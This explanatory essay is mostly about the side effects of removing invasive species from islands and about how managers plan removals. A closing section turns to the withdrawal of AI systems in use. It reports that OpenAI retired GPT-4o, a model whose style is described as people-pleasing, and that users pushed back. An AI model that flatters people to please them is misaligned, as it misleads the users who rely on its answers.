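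The later evidence is reassuring but limited. By 2006 forest covered about 223 hectares, compared with about 162 hectares in the year after the hunt, although the two surveys may have drawn the forest's edge differently. By 2000 skinks had increased greatly, but birds showed no significant change. Environment Hawai‘i's *Hawai‘i Conservation Conference, Part II* later reported that megapodes and fruit bats had increased.

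The plots covered only 26 square metres in total, and no part of the island still had goats for comparison. But the alternative to the vine was a forest where goats ate every seedling, so removing the goats very probably left the native trees better off, even in the valley.

### Fennel on Santa Cruz Island

Fennel, a tall Mediterranean herb, reached Santa Cruz Island in the late 1800s. This is the same island where pigs had attracted the golden eagles that killed the foxes. For about a century fennel grew thinly in many of the grasslands and dominated only a few spots. Brenton and Klinger (1994), in *Modeling the expansion and control of fennel (Foeniculum vulgare)*, describe how it spread after The Nature Conservancy cleared livestock from the western nine-tenths of the island. Hunters killed more than 36,000 sheep between 1981 and 1987, and in 1988 the organisation removed the remaining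 1,500 or so cattle in six months. Rainfall recovered in 1991 after several years of drought, and within three years fennel dominated almost 10 per cent of the island, or roughly 25 square kilometres.

Brenton and Klinger thought four things combined to cause this. Fennel came from a similar climate, and it grows and sets seed in late summer, when almost every other herb on the island has died back. The livestock that had eaten it were gone, and then it rained. Brenton and Klinger considered the rapid removal of the livestock the most important factor but thought no single one would have been enough.

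Their evidence for the role of livestock is mostly timing, and the drought ended only three years after the cattle left. Slides from Rob Klinger's later talk, *Desire, disappointment, surprises, and food webs*, show that fennel increased most where cattle had been most numerous. This pattern would be expected if cattle had been suppressing fennel, but also if they had spread its seed and left bare soil for it to grow in. A better test would have compared fennel in the west with fennel on the island's eastern tenth, which had similar weather and kept its sheep until the late 1990s.

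Brenton and Klinger summarised the process in a state-transition model, in which events such as grazing or fire move vegetation between several lasting states. Before Europeans came, the land shifted between native grassland and coastal scrub. Moderate grazing turned this into grassland dominated by introduced species, with a little fennel, and heavy grazing turned it into largely bare ground. Removing the grazers without doing anything else moves both of these states to a fourth, dominated by fennel.

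The model therefore has no direct route back to native grassland. Grazing replaced it with introduced grassland, but ending the grazing does not reverse that change, because fennel seed is now in the soil and many of the native plants have gone. Returning to anything like the original state takes years of herbicide, cutting or burning. Brenton and Klinger expected the same result on Santa Rosa and Santa Catalina islands if managers removed the cattle, goats, deer and elk there.

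Brenton and Klinger's own attempts to kill fennel showed that the plants replacing it could also be introduced ones. They chose a herbicide that kills broad-leaved plants but spares grasses, partly because grass would protect the soil and make it harder for fennel seedlings to return. They sprayed plots with different strengths and formulations of it. Spraying in the wet season reduced fennel cover by 50 to 90 per cent, and the reduction lasted. Plots sprayed in the dry season were close to their former state again within a year. Grass replaced the fennel as it declined, but the ratio of native to introduced plants did not change.

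Restoring native plants may require sowing them. Power, Stanley and colleagues (2014), in *Native plant recovery in study plots after fennel (Foeniculum vulgare) control*, compared seeded and unseeded plots at two places on the island. At Smugglers Cove, native cover increased significantly only where they had sown native seed, and introduced annual grasses took over the other plots. At Scorpion Anchorage, native plants increased with or without sowing, and so did introduced plants other than fennel. The team attributes the difference to the soil, which still contains plenty of native seed in some places and very little in others.

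### Whether native plants gained

The grasslands on Santa Cruz also changed after the grazers left. In a chapter of Veitch and Clout's volume, Klinger, Schuyler and Sterner report on grassland plots they surveyed in seven years between 1984 and 1993. Plants covered more of the ground after the sheep had gone, but much of the growth was introduced grass. About a third of the species in the plots were introduced, but they made up more than two-thirds of the plants recorded. The number of species per plot peaked in the late 1980s and then fell.

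The island's rarer plants did better. Of the 43 plants on Santa Cruz that grow only on California's islands, 33 were found in more one-kilometre squares in 1995–96 than in 1991–92, and four were found in fewer. One shrub, known from a single population of six stems in 1991, had 48 stems there by 1997, and searchers found two more populations.

Two of the rarest plants, both found only on Santa Cruz, declined badly. The density of a succulent, *Dudleya nesiotica*, fell from 30.6 stems per square metre in 1993 to 3.6 in 1998, as introduced grass and its litter built up around it. A small annual, *Thysanocarpus conchuliferus*, grew at 11 of its 14 known sites in 1991 but at only one in 1998. Introduced grass had thickened at all the sites, and pigs had dug up five of them.

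The team attributes the 33 increases to the eradication, but both surveys took place after the sheep and cattle had gone. They measure changes during the recovery and miss its first three years. The first survey also came at the end of a drought, so better rain may account for some of the increase. The two declines should weigh more than the general improvement, because a plant that lives on only one island cannot recolonize from elsewhere if it dies out there.

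Over a longer period, shrubs replaced much of the grass. *Passive Recovery of Vegetation after Herbivore Eradication on Santa Cruz Island, California* (Beltran, Kreidler and colleagues, 2014) compared maps made from aerial photographs taken in 1985 and 2005. Managers did little replanting between those years.

| Tallest vegetation | Share of island, 1985 (%) | Share of island, 2005 (%) |
|---|---|---|
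| Grasses | 67.5 | 20.5 |
| Bare ground | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| Coastal sage scrub | 3.3 | 48.5 |
| Chaparral (dense evergreen shrubs) | 14.6 | 21.0 |
| All woody vegetation | 25.7 | 77.2 |

The team also returned in 2012 to a steep slope where researchers had recorded the vegetation in 1980, and compared old and new photographs of 17 nearby scenes. Woody cover rose by 23 percentage points on the slope and by 26 in the photographs, about half the increase on the maps. The maps cover the whole island, so all three figures could be right. Every woody plant on the 2012 transects was native.

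All three methods record only the tallest plants at each point, so they miss grass growing under shrubs. On the slope, 84 per cent of the non-woody plants were still introduced species. The maps also have no category for fennel, so they can't show whether it has retreated. Even so, woody plants now cover most of an island that was mostly grass and bare soil, as the managers had hoped when they defined recovery as more native-dominated vegetation.

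Ten years after the sheep hunt, the main visible results in the grasslands were fennel and introduced grass. The scrub took longer to recover. Once it grew, it probably had an advantage, because fennel can't invade shrub communities with a closed canopy. But where fennel became dense first, Klinger recorded fewer young woody plants than in ordinary grassland, so early weeds may delay recovery for many years.

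Klinger found fewer native herb species where fennel was thicker, although his correlation implies that fennel cover explained only about 16 per cent of the variation. But fennel also became useful to some animals. Of the island's vegetation types, only chaparral had a greater variety of birds than fennel. Song sparrows, red-winged blackbirds and lazuli buntings were associated with fennel, while horned larks and western meadowlarks avoided it. Native deer mice survived more than two and a half times as well in fennel as in grassland. Fennel thickets also protected the pigs, and by 1999 managers were considering destroying the thickets with fire and aerial herbicide, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999).

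Within a decade of its spread, fennel had therefore become cover for native mice and birds, and killing it quickly would have removed that cover. None of those species was in danger of extinction, but in San Francisco Bay an already endangered bird had come to rely on an introduced plant in the same way.

### Cordgrass and rails in San Francisco Bay

The California clapper rail, now usually called the California Ridgway's rail, is a marsh bird found only in San Francisco Bay. It used to nest among native plants, including cordgrass (*Spartina*), a tall grass that grows in salt marsh. In the mid-1970s the US Army Corps of Engineers planted a cordgrass from the Atlantic coast to help reclaim marshland, and it crossed with the native species. The hybrid spread over about 800 acres (320 hectares). UC Davis' *When eradicating invasive species threatens endangered species recovery* names the hybrid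 and urban development as main reasons for the loss of much of the rail's native habitat.

The hybrid cordgrass had helped to destroy the clapper rail's old nesting places and then provided new ones. Crews began to eradicate it in 2005 and had removed about 92 per cent by 2014. High Country News' *The cordgrass and the clapper rail* reports that the number of rails fell by nearly 50 per cent during the programme. The US Fish and Wildlife Service, which is responsible for protecting the bird, ordered a halt to the eradication, and crews stopped treating some of the marshes.

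As on Marion Island and Macquarie, the timing alone does not prove that the removal caused the fall. Comparing rail numbers in treated and untreated marshes would give stronger evidence than a total for the whole bay. But the mechanism here is direct, because the rails were nesting in the plants that the crews were killing. The Fish and Wildlife Service also had to decide while the birds were still declining, and more of them could have died if it had waited for certainty.

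A permanent halt would have put the native marsh at risk, because cordgrass that crews leave alone keeps setting seed and can spread back into marshes they have cleared. It can also cross with native cordgrass that restorers plant nearby. The rail would have remained dependent on the plant that was replacing the native marsh.

*Optimal approaches for balancing invasive species eradication and endangered species management* (Lampert, Hastings and colleagues, 2014) models this conflict using data on the plant, the bird and the costs of the work. Managers in the model have a limited budget to spend over many years on killing the hybrid and restoring native cordgrass. The model searches for the spending schedule that best balances getting rid of the hybrid with letting the rail recover.

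If eradication or restoration is the only aim, it is best to go as fast as possible. If both are aims, it is best to treat the hybrid less intensively over a longer period, because rails need somewhere to nest every year, and more money can speed up the killing of the hybrid much more easily than the growth of the native marsh. If crews get far ahead of the regrowth, the birds have little cover for a few years. Matching the pace of treatment to the regrowth lets rails move from the hybrid to the native marsh.

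The slower schedule is better only if the native plants come back. Otherwise it would postpone the same loss of habitat. Lampert and colleagues stress that meeting both goals requires restoring native cordgrass, and that managers may need to move spending between years. Alan Hastings, one of the team, told UC Davis that managers needed much more flexibility over when they spend their budgets. An agency that must spend its whole grant by a fixed date would have a reason to clear the marsh too quickly.

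The model's result depends on the weight assigned to the rail's recovery. In Willapa Bay, Washington, managers had nearly eradicated cordgrass by 2014. The California rail doesn't live there, so the model's reason for going slowly did not apply.

### Tamarisk, a beetle and a flycatcher

In 2014, UC Davis knew of only one other case in which eradicating an invader had threatened the recovery of an endangered species, although the island foxes of Santa Cruz seem to qualify too. The case it knew of involved tamarisk, an introduced tree that grows thickly along rivers in the American Southwest, where the endangered southwestern willow flycatcher nests in it. Managers cancelled a programme to eradicate tamarisk in the areas where the birds were using it.

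Cancelling tamarisk removal had a limited effect because of the method used. One of the main controls for tamarisk is a leaf beetle from its native range in Eurasia that strips the trees of their foliage. The US Department of Agriculture ended its permits for releasing the beetle in 2010, but beetles already in the wild kept spreading.

Crews using herbicide can stop at the edge of a marsh and come back in a later year, but nobody can withdraw a beetle population, which may defoliate a tree while birds are nesting in it. Managers have therefore mostly lost the option of slowing the removal for flycatchers in the beetles' path. Their remaining option is to have native trees such as willows growing nearby before the beetles arrive. On dammed or diverted rivers, that may mean changing the water supply as well as planting.

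### How fast the replacement grows

A simple calculation, which none of these researchers published, shows how removal speed and replacement speed work together. Suppose an introduced plant covers a whole marsh and provides all the nesting cover. Managers clear it at a yearly rate m, and native plants fill the cleared ground at a yearly rate g. If I, B and N are the shares of the marsh that are under the invader, bare, and under native plants, then:

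dI/dt = −mI

dB/dt = mI − gB

dN/dt = gB

The bare share starts at zero, rises to a peak and falls back to zero as the native plants take over. The height of the peak depends only on the ratio of the two rates, x = m/g:

largest bare share = x^(1/(1 − x))

| Removal rate compared with replacement rate | Cover missing at the worst moment |
|---|---|
| Ten times as fast | 77% |
| Twice as fast | 50% |
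| Equal | 37% |
| Half as fast | 25% |
| A tenth as fast | 8% |

A removal that takes twenty years can therefore do as much harm at its worst moment as one that takes two, if the replacement is also ten times slower. Clearing 92 per cent of the hybrid cordgrass in nine years at a steady rate would mean removing about a quarter of what was left each year. Native plants would have had to fill the cleared ground at a similar rate just to keep the worst shortage to 37 per cent. The real loss of cover would have been smaller wherever rails were already nesting in other plants.

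In the equations, slower removal does not reduce the total time that ground stays bare. Each piece of ground is bare for an average of 1/g years however fast managers work, or five years at a replacement rate (g) of 0.2 a year. Slower removal spreads out the bare periods so that less ground is bare at once. This helps a small population because one severe shortage can kill most of the breeding birds, while a long mild one may not. Replanting raises g, which makes the shortage both less severe and shorter.

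Managers must also remove a species faster than it reproduces, which Veitch and Clout list among the standard conditions for eradication. The equations assume that the invader doesn't spread during removal. If cordgrass spreads by 20 per cent a year and crews clear 15 per cent, they will never finish, even if the slower pace helps the rails in the meantime.

Removing grazing animals slowly is usually a poor choice. Goats that survive a half-finished hunt keep eating seedlings and breeding, and Kessler considered keeping up momentum one of the two most important things in clearing Sarigan. Sheep on Santa Cruz were destroying the cover that native plants and animals needed, so leaving them longer would have slowed its return. The ground there was already bare or grazed, and the danger was that weeds would cover it before native plants could.

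Managers who remove grazers can therefore do more by helping the native plants than by delaying the hunt. They can kill the weeds most likely to spread while the animals are still keeping them scarce, and have native seed ready for places where little remains in the soil. Starting early matters because, as Veitch and Clout point out, plants with dormant seed in the soil are much harder to eradicate than mammals. Hunters cleared Sarigan of all but a few goats in two months, while Brenton and Klinger were still testing how to kill fennel several years after the last cattle had left.

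## How often removal backfires, and how managers plan for it

Macquarie Island and Santa Cruz Island are well known partly because something went wrong there, so they are a poor guide to how often removals go wrong. A fairer estimate has to include the many eradications that attracted little attention.

### What happened to native animals

Jones, Holmes and colleagues (2016) made the broadest attempt, in *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains*. They selected removals of invasive mammals from a global database of island eradications, limited to the eight countries that have carried out most of them. They excluded removals with poor records and islands that had been reinvaded. They searched published studies and interviewed experts to learn what had happened to native animals.

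They found that seven native species lost ground on six islands, while 236 gained on 181. If each species on each island counts as one population, 596 populations gained and eight lost, or about 75 gains for each loss. The team counted a loss only if the population had not recovered 3 to 17 years after the eradication, and they expected four of the eight to recover fully eventually.

Four species also moved to a lower-risk category on the Red List, the international ranking of species by extinction risk, and none moved to a higher-risk one. One was the island fox, which managers on Santa Cruz had protected by moving most of the eagles before they removed the pigs. Another was Cook's petrel, whose breeding had declined on Little Barrier Island after the cats were removed but before the rats were. A survey at the wrong time could have recorded either species as a loss.

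In 239 of the 596 gains, people had carried the animals to the island after the invader was gone. These gains are real benefits, but they are weak evidence of how the rest of the ecosystem responded. Excluding them leaves 357 gains, or about 45 for each loss. The count also weights every population equally, although about half of the species that gained were in the Red List's lowest category of risk. Losing one population of an animal found nowhere else could outweigh many gains among those low-risk species.

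Neither ratio is the chance that a removal will backfire. The team looked for reports of unchanged populations and found none, which reflects what researchers publish more than what happened on the islands.

Losses are probably under-recorded. The survey left out plants, so it could not include the tussock that rabbits stripped on Macquarie or the fennel that spread on Santa Cruz. Its searches ended in April 2014, before Travers and colleagues reported the decline in Macquarie's skuas. *Decadal change in seabird‐driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories* notes that monitoring is still rare after managers confirm that the invader is gone, and that it usually covers a few species that may not represent the rest. If those are the species that managers hoped to help, they can easily miss harm to others.

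But gains are under-recorded too, and they are harder to publish than unexpected harm. Jones and colleagues listed 107 highly threatened species that had probably benefited because they breed on cleared islands, but researchers had documented a benefit for only 21. The team blamed a lack of monitoring, which is plausible, although missing data cannot confirm it.

Even if researchers had recorded every gain but only one loss in ten, the true totals would be 596 gains and 80 losses, or more than seven gains for each loss. Lasting harm to native animals therefore looks like the exception, though nobody can put a reliable percentage on it.

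### Whether the invader goes, and stays away

A removal can also fail to eliminate the invader. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool*, counted 1,550 eradication attempts on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Of the 1,227 completed attempts they used to calculate success, which excluded islands that the invader later reached again, 1,081 (88 per cent) succeeded. Success here means only that the target species was gone, so the figure does not show whether native species recovered.

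| Invader | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate (%) | Removed, but later returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 545 | 74 | 88 | 135 |
| Mice | 51 | 19 | 73 | 7 |
| Cats | 80 | 12 | 87 | 5 |
| Rabbits and hares | 74 | 7 | 91 | 1 |
| Goats and other hoofed animals except pigs | 150 | 13 | 92 | 4 |

Counting every later return as a failure lowers the overall success rate from 88 to 78 per cent. Rats account for most of the difference, since they came back after about one in five initially successful eradications. Spatz and colleagues warn that managers under-report failures, so the true rates are probably lower. *Decadal change in seabird‐driven isotopes* gives a higher total of more than 1,500 successes on over 960 islands, but this may include records that Spatz's team excluded for poor quality. According to *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population*,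 attempts to eradicate black rats fail 2 to 2.4 times as often in the tropics as in temperate regions.

Some invaders return because people bring them back. Carrion, Donlan and colleagues (2011), in *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands*, list nine times people put goats back on cleared islands. Some did it for food, and others to put pressure on the national park during disputes over fishing permits. At a protest in 2004, protesters displayed a sign threatening to release goats on Fernandina, the only large island in the archipelago that had never had introduced grazers.

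### Eleven years on Hawadax Island

Most monitoring follows a few species, so it rarely shows whether a whole community has recovered. Hawadax, in Alaska's Aleutian Islands, is an exception. Rats probably came ashore there from a Japanese shipwreck in the 1780s, adding a fourth level to a food chain that usually has three. They killed the shorebirds that ate snails, limpets and other seaweed grazers on the rocks, which left the shore with many grazers and less seaweed.

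Managers poisoned the rats in 2008. *Indirect effects of invasive rat removal result in recovery of island rocky intertidal community structure* (Kurle, Zilliacus and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the shore from that year, 2013 and 2019. The researchers had a forecast to test, because an earlier comparison of Aleutian islands with and without rats had shown what each kind of shore looks like.

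After five years there were five times as many oystercatchers and more than twice as many gulls on the beaches. But the shore had hardly changed, and the only grazers that had clearly declined were isopods, which are small crustaceans. After eleven years there were nine times as many oystercatchers as at the start, snails had fallen from about 360 per square metre to 31, and leafy seaweed had spread from about 26 per cent of the rock surface to 38 per cent.

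Of the nine kinds of plant and animal that could be compared with the earlier survey, seven had changed as forecast. Barnacles and tunicates (sea squirts) had not, perhaps because the birds rarely eat them. Sea urchins had not declined either, but sea otters control them more than birds do, and otters have been scarce in the Aleutians since the 1990s.

The team surveyed no untreated island in the same years, so some other change in the ocean could have contributed. The obvious candidate is a marine heatwave between 2013 and 2015, but it reduced seaweed elsewhere in Alaska, while seaweed increased on Hawadax. The changes also matched an earlier forecast, which is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison alone.

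Bait also killed 320 gulls on Hawadax. Jones and colleagues report that gull numbers and nests rose at least tenfold within a year, while Kurle's beach counts show a 2.3-fold rise after five years and a 2.9-fold rise after eleven. In both sets of counts, gulls outnumbered the pre-poisoning population within five years.

### Removing one invader of two

Ballari and colleagues reached a much gloomier result in the study that accompanied their imaginary food webs. They searched for experiments that compared a native species living with two invasive vertebrates and the same species living with only one. On average, the native species did no better with one invader than with two in any group of results.

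The search returned 403 articles, but only eight met the conditions, and these supplied 128 observations, such as measurements of growth or survival. The team expressed each observation as a Hedges' d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. A negative value means the native species did worse with one invader than with two.

The effects were small. The average was −0.13 for invasive fish, so a typical native animal living with one invader did about as well as one at the 45th percentile among those living with two. The average for mammals was −0.25, which corresponds to about the 40th percentile. When the removed invader was a plant-eater, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

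These results are weak evidence about eradications. Of the 128 observations, 93 concern invasive fish, 16 amphibians and only 19 mammals. North America accounts for 106 and islands for only 19. In 106 of the 128, both invaders were carnivores, and two carnivores are especially likely to suppress each other. Two of the eight studies examined how young Atlantic salmon coped with introduced relatives in Ontario. Short experiments like these can show how animals compete, but not what happens on an island in the decade after rats are eradicated.

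The observations are also not fully independent, because many came from the same few studies. Ballari's team partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with one measurement for each combination of species, and obtained similar averages. They also plotted effect against sample size and found no sign that unwelcome results were missing, but a plot based on only eight studies is weak evidence.

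The analysis does address a common situation, though, since Jones and colleagues found that 49 of 134 cleared islands with highly threatened animals still had between one and nine other invasive mammals. Hawadax was in that position for 24 years, because managers removed its introduced foxes in 1984 but its rats only in 2008. When the rat campaign began, researchers found just one oystercatcher nest. Nobody had counted the birds before the foxes were removed, so that removal may have helped a little, but the recovery came after managers removed the rats.

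### Forecasting from the shape of a food web

Managers usually know which species eat which, but rarely know how many rats a cat eats or how many seedlings a rabbit destroys. Qualitative modelling starts from what they know. Researchers draw the food web and mark each link as harmful or helpful. They then give the links random strengths, remove a species and see which others increase or decline. They repeat this thousands of times, with new random strengths each time, to see how often each outcome occurs.

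A small invented case shows what such a model can and cannot do. Cats eat rats and birds, and rats eat birds. Let c be the direct harm that one cat does to birds, p the harm that one rat does to birds, k the effect of one cat on rats, and s the strength with which rats limit one another through competition. If each effect is proportional to the number of animals, removing cats helps the birds when

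c × s > k × p

If all four strengths are random numbers between 0 and 1, each side is equally likely to be larger, so the forecast is no better than a coin toss. If fieldwork then shows that cats do a lot of direct harm, so that c lies between 0.5 and 1, the chance that the birds gain rises to about 66 per cent. A diagram alone can show that an outcome is uncertain, and even one rough measurement can improve the forecast.

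Raymond, McInnes and colleagues (2011), in *Qualitative modelling of invasive species eradication on subantarctic Macquarie Island*, applied this approach to the plan to remove the island's rabbits, rats and mice. Dana Bergstrom, whose 2009 paper had blamed the rabbit boom on the removal of the cats, was on the team. In the modelling, native wildlife generally still suffered when only one or two of the three species were removed, but removing all three together brought back the tussock and the seabirds.

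The model also showed two risks. Starlings and redpolls, small birds that had flown to the island by themselves in the early 1900s, might increase once the mammals had gone and affect the plants and larger invertebrates. The mice might also survive. Pyper reports in *Subantarctic islands in the spotlight* that mice survived in nearly half of the simulations that targeted all three species, partly because rats seemed to suppress mice in some places.

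The mice were eradicated. One success is consistent with a forecast of roughly even odds, but Spatz's 73 per cent success rate for mice suggests that the model was somewhat pessimistic. The model was published in February 2011, after managers had already made one attempt, so it was more a check on their plan than a basis for it.

### How many rats are too many

Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, began eradicating its cats in 2010 and planned to remove its rats later. Cats and rats both eat the young of the red-tailed tropicbird, a seabird that nests on the ground. Buckley, Han and colleagues (2022) developed another qualitative method for such cases in *Predicting the ecosystem-wide impacts of eradication with limited information*. Their group recommended controlling the rats at the same time as the cats, though removing every rat was unrealistic.

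*Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control* therefore asks how many rats the tropicbirds could withstand, instead of trying to predict how many there will be. Its measure is a ratio:

η = chicks hatched this season that will survive to breed ÷ adults lost this season

If η is above 1, the bird population grows, and if it is below 1, it shrinks.

The team based its estimates of the losses on each predator's energy needs. A cat weighing 3.25 kilograms needs about 1,900 kilojoules a day, and an adult tropicbird provides about 7,600. A cat that gets 38 per cent of its food from adult tropicbirds would therefore kill one about every eleven days. By the same reasoning, each rat does far less damage, and six or seven together would eat about one egg during the 42-day incubation period.

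Setting η to 1 gives the largest number of rats the birds can bear:

rats = 1,607 − 77 × cats

The 77 is the number of rats that do as much harm as one cat. The limit is about 840 rats if ten cats remain and 1,607 if none do, although one passage of the paper gives 1,407 for the second figure. The birds gain as long as rats increase by fewer than 77 for each cat removed. At exactly 77, the birds are as likely to lose as to gain, so a cautious manager would act at a much lower number, perhaps 30, the lower end of the team's range.

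Managers can check for mesopredator release by counting rats, which is easier than counting tropicbirds on sharp cliffs and in dense forest. Rat counts also give an earlier warning, since a shortage of chicks takes years to show up among breeding adults.

The limit is uncertain. Without cats, its 95 per cent range runs from 103 to 5,910 rats. The model uses cat diet data from the Galápagos and rat diet data from an island in New Zealand, and the share of eggs in the rats' diet is a guess. It also assumes that every rat regularly eats tropicbird eggs and chicks. Christmas Island covers 135 square kilometres, so 1,607 rats would be only about one for every eight hectares. The limit makes sense only for rats living near the nests, so managers would need to count those.

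### Order, substitutes and stopping

Forecasts like these help managers choose the order and pace of removal, as when they moved the eagles before removing the pigs on Santa Cruz and slowed the clearing of cordgrass in San Francisco Bay. If one invader is suppressing another, managers can remove the suppressed one first or both together.

Removing invasive species in the wrong order can be expensive. After managers eradicated black rats on Palmyra, a Pacific atoll, native trees recovered. But the rats had also been eating the seeds of introduced coconut palms, which then spread quickly and are poor nesting sites for seabirds. *An invasive appetite* puts the cost of controlling the palms at more than US$2.2 million, and argues that controlling them before removing the rats would have been cheaper. Early control doesn't always work. Carrion and colleagues report that blackberry became more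 common in the highlands of Santiago after hunters removed the goats there, even though crews had been controlling weeds during the hunt. Native birds kept spreading its seeds.

Weeding on Santiago was an attempt to replace a useful part of what the invader had been doing. Such a substitute has to last as long as the invader is absent, and Macquarie's myxoma virus did not. A returning native species is the safest substitute because it needs neither a supplier nor a yearly budget. Jones and colleagues found that people had reintroduced 122 populations of land birds to cleared islands but only 12 of seabirds, although methods for bringing seabirds back exist.

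Captivity protects animals from the removal method but not from the loss of the invader. Before catching a rare bird, keepers need to know what it will eat, how large a cage it needs, whether it will tolerate company and how long the danger will last. After rats were baited on South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, monitors found the first dead skuas, pintails (a native duck) and sheathbills (white scavenging birds) within a week. The Government of South Georgia and the South Sandwich Islands (2017) reports that monitors checked some areas for up to two months and were still finding fresh carcasses when they stopped. The bait contained a dye that glows green under ultraviolet light, so examiners could tell which birds had eaten poison. This helps to distinguish poisoning from deaths caused by the loss of food.

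Monitoring is most useful when managers decide beforehand what result would make them change course. Once an eradication is nearly complete, however, stopping wastes almost all the earlier work. On Santiago, the goats would have bred back if hunters had stopped with 1,000 of the nearly 80,000 left. Hunting those last 1,000 took 18 months and cost US$2 million, about a third of the total. The final goats cost more than US$10,000 each, compared with US$10 to US$100 for most of the others.

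The best time to set a rule for stopping is therefore before the campaign, or during a trial on part of the island. After that, a bad result should lead to extra work, such as killing rats near nests or clearing a weed, rather than a halt. After the main goat hunt on Isabela, in the Galápagos, hunters left 266 "Judas goats", radio-collared animals that seek out other goats, to expose any survivors or new arrivals.

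### Macquarie Island, 2010 to 2014

The eradication of Macquarie's rabbits, rats and mice used several of these methods. All three species would eat the same poisoned cereal bait, so Springer, who ran the project, considered it cheaper and more efficient to target them together. Doing so also avoided releasing one species by removing another. The managers had learned from the 2001 eradication of rats on New Zealand's Campbell Island.

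The first attempt failed because of the weather. The ship left almost a month late because its 20-year survey was due, and helicopters began spreading bait on 2 June 2010. Low cloud and wind then grounded them for three weeks. In late July, with about 8 per cent of the island baited, the managers gave up. Their permits required them to finish by the start of September, before wildlife returned in large numbers, and continuing would have killed more birds with no assurance of finishing. The stopping rule worked, though it delayed the project by a year.

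Staff found 960 carcasses after that partial baiting, and the federal government ordered a review. The reviewers concluded that abandoning the project would do the ecosystem more harm than the likely deaths from continuing it.

On the advice of a New Zealand group of eradication experts, the managers then changed their method by releasing rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus in February 2011, about two and a half months before the first new bait drop. Staff spread the virus at ten sites on 200 kilograms of hand-grated carrots, and most of the island's rabbits died.

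The managers had to let the carcasses rot or be eaten before laying any poison, so that skuas and giant petrels would feed on unpoisoned rabbits. But if they waited too long, the plants would grow back and the surviving rabbits might ignore the bait. The virus also had to do much less than myxoma virus once had, because it needed to work only once.

Helicopters baited the whole island twice in May and June 2011, and baited the places that rats and rabbits liked best a third time. Staff searched harder than in 2010 and found 1,464 carcasses. The number per hectare baited fell from 0.93 in 2010 to 0.11 in 2011. At the 2010 rate, baiting the whole island would have produced nearly 12,000 carcasses.

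The comparison does not isolate the effect of the virus, because the area baited in 2010 was small and may have had more scavengers than average, and some of the birds most at risk had already died by 2011. Even so, the virus very likely saved many birds, given the eightfold fall despite two bait drops and a more thorough search. Springer thought burying carcasses helped much less, because scavengers had usually reached them first.

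After the baiting, hunters with trained dogs searched for surviving rabbits. They expected more than a hundred but killed only 13, including a litter of four young found in November 2011. After that nobody found any sign of a live rabbit, so the teams moved from hunting to monitoring and kept searching for two more years. By March 2014 they had walked more than 92,000 kilometres. Staff also found mouse droppings in cargo that reached the island after the baiting, a sign that mice could have been reintroduced.

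The managers expected a lasting drop in skua numbers once the rabbits were gone, and Springer described the rabbit-fed population on the plateau as unlikely to survive without them. They accepted this decline and used the virus to reduce the avoidable losses from poisoning.

### Marion Island's mice

Springer now manages operations for the project to eradicate mice from Marion Island, which covers about 30,000 hectares, more than twice the area of Macquarie. The mice multiplied as the climate grew drier, and they now kill adult albatrosses as well as petrel chicks.

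The Mouse-Free Marion Project postponed its baiting from 2025 to 2026 to learn why mice had survived recent eradication attempts on Gough Island in the South Atlantic and Midway Atoll in the Pacific. *An update on the Mouse-Free Marion (MFM) Project* (Wolfaardt and Makhado, 2026) now gives 2029 as the target, if the money and permits are in place. After a pledge of US$10 million from a Swiss foundation, the project had about 60 per cent of the funds it needed, according to ACAP's *The Mouse-Free Marion Project secures a US$10 million pledge*.

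Much of the current work is on whether every mouse will find enough bait. In a trial in May 2025, mice ate the bait readily and also stored some of it, but mouse density in the plot did not fall to zero. Wolfaardt and Makhado think mice probably moved in from untreated ground nearby. In a repeat that August, the mice took much less bait. The project is also testing smaller pellets, because 1-gram pellets would put twice as many on the ground as the standard 2-gram ones for the same weight of bait. An even smaller type broke up in the spreader and drifted in the wind.

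The *Mouse Free Marion Project Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) describes a larger trial planned for April and May 2027. Helicopters will bait 1,050 hectares twice, in a strip running seven kilometres from the coast to the polar desert, and staff will measure how quickly the bait disappears in each habitat. Other researchers are recording the island's current state so that they can measure later changes against it. They can also see what Marion might become by looking at neighbouring Prince Edward Island, which has no rodents and far more insects and plants.

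A cascade seems less likely on Marion than it was on Macquarie after the cats were removed. Mice are the only introduced mammals left on Marion, so removing them cannot release another. Introduced plants or insects that the mice now eat could still spread, as coconut palms did on Palmyra. *An invasive appetite* predicted that two introduced plants on Midway would spread if the mice there were removed, and recommended controlling the plants first.

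Researchers expect poisoning to be the main harm, especially to the black-faced sheathbill, a scavenger that also eats invertebrates. In a thesis on the island, McClelland (2013) recommended removing the mice partly because the sheathbill would then have more invertebrates to eat, but warned that the operation could kill many sheathbills unless managers planned carefully. Researchers have tested ways of keeping the birds in captivity during the baiting. The carcasses on South Georgia suggest that keepers would have to hold them for more than two months.

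## What has happened when AI systems in use were withdrawn

Companies and governments have withdrawn AI systems in use, by choice or under legal order, and server failures have cut off others. Nearly all the documented cases involve tools that answer a person, who then decides what to do. The exception is Waymo's driverless cars, which act without anyone approving each move. As with the rails that nested in hybrid cordgrass, the harm depends largely on what takes over and how soon.

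### A chatbot model removed twice

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, a new language model for its chatbot ChatGPT, and removed the older models people had been choosing, including GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints that began almost immediately. Some users said workflows they had built no longer worked. Others had grown attached to GPT-4o, whose style The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) calls people-pleasing. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to.

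OpenAI announced the second removal before it took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "plenty of notice", according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on any given day.

That figure understates the remaining demand. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so most users could not have chosen it. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 per cent of them is probably hundreds of thousands of people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model.

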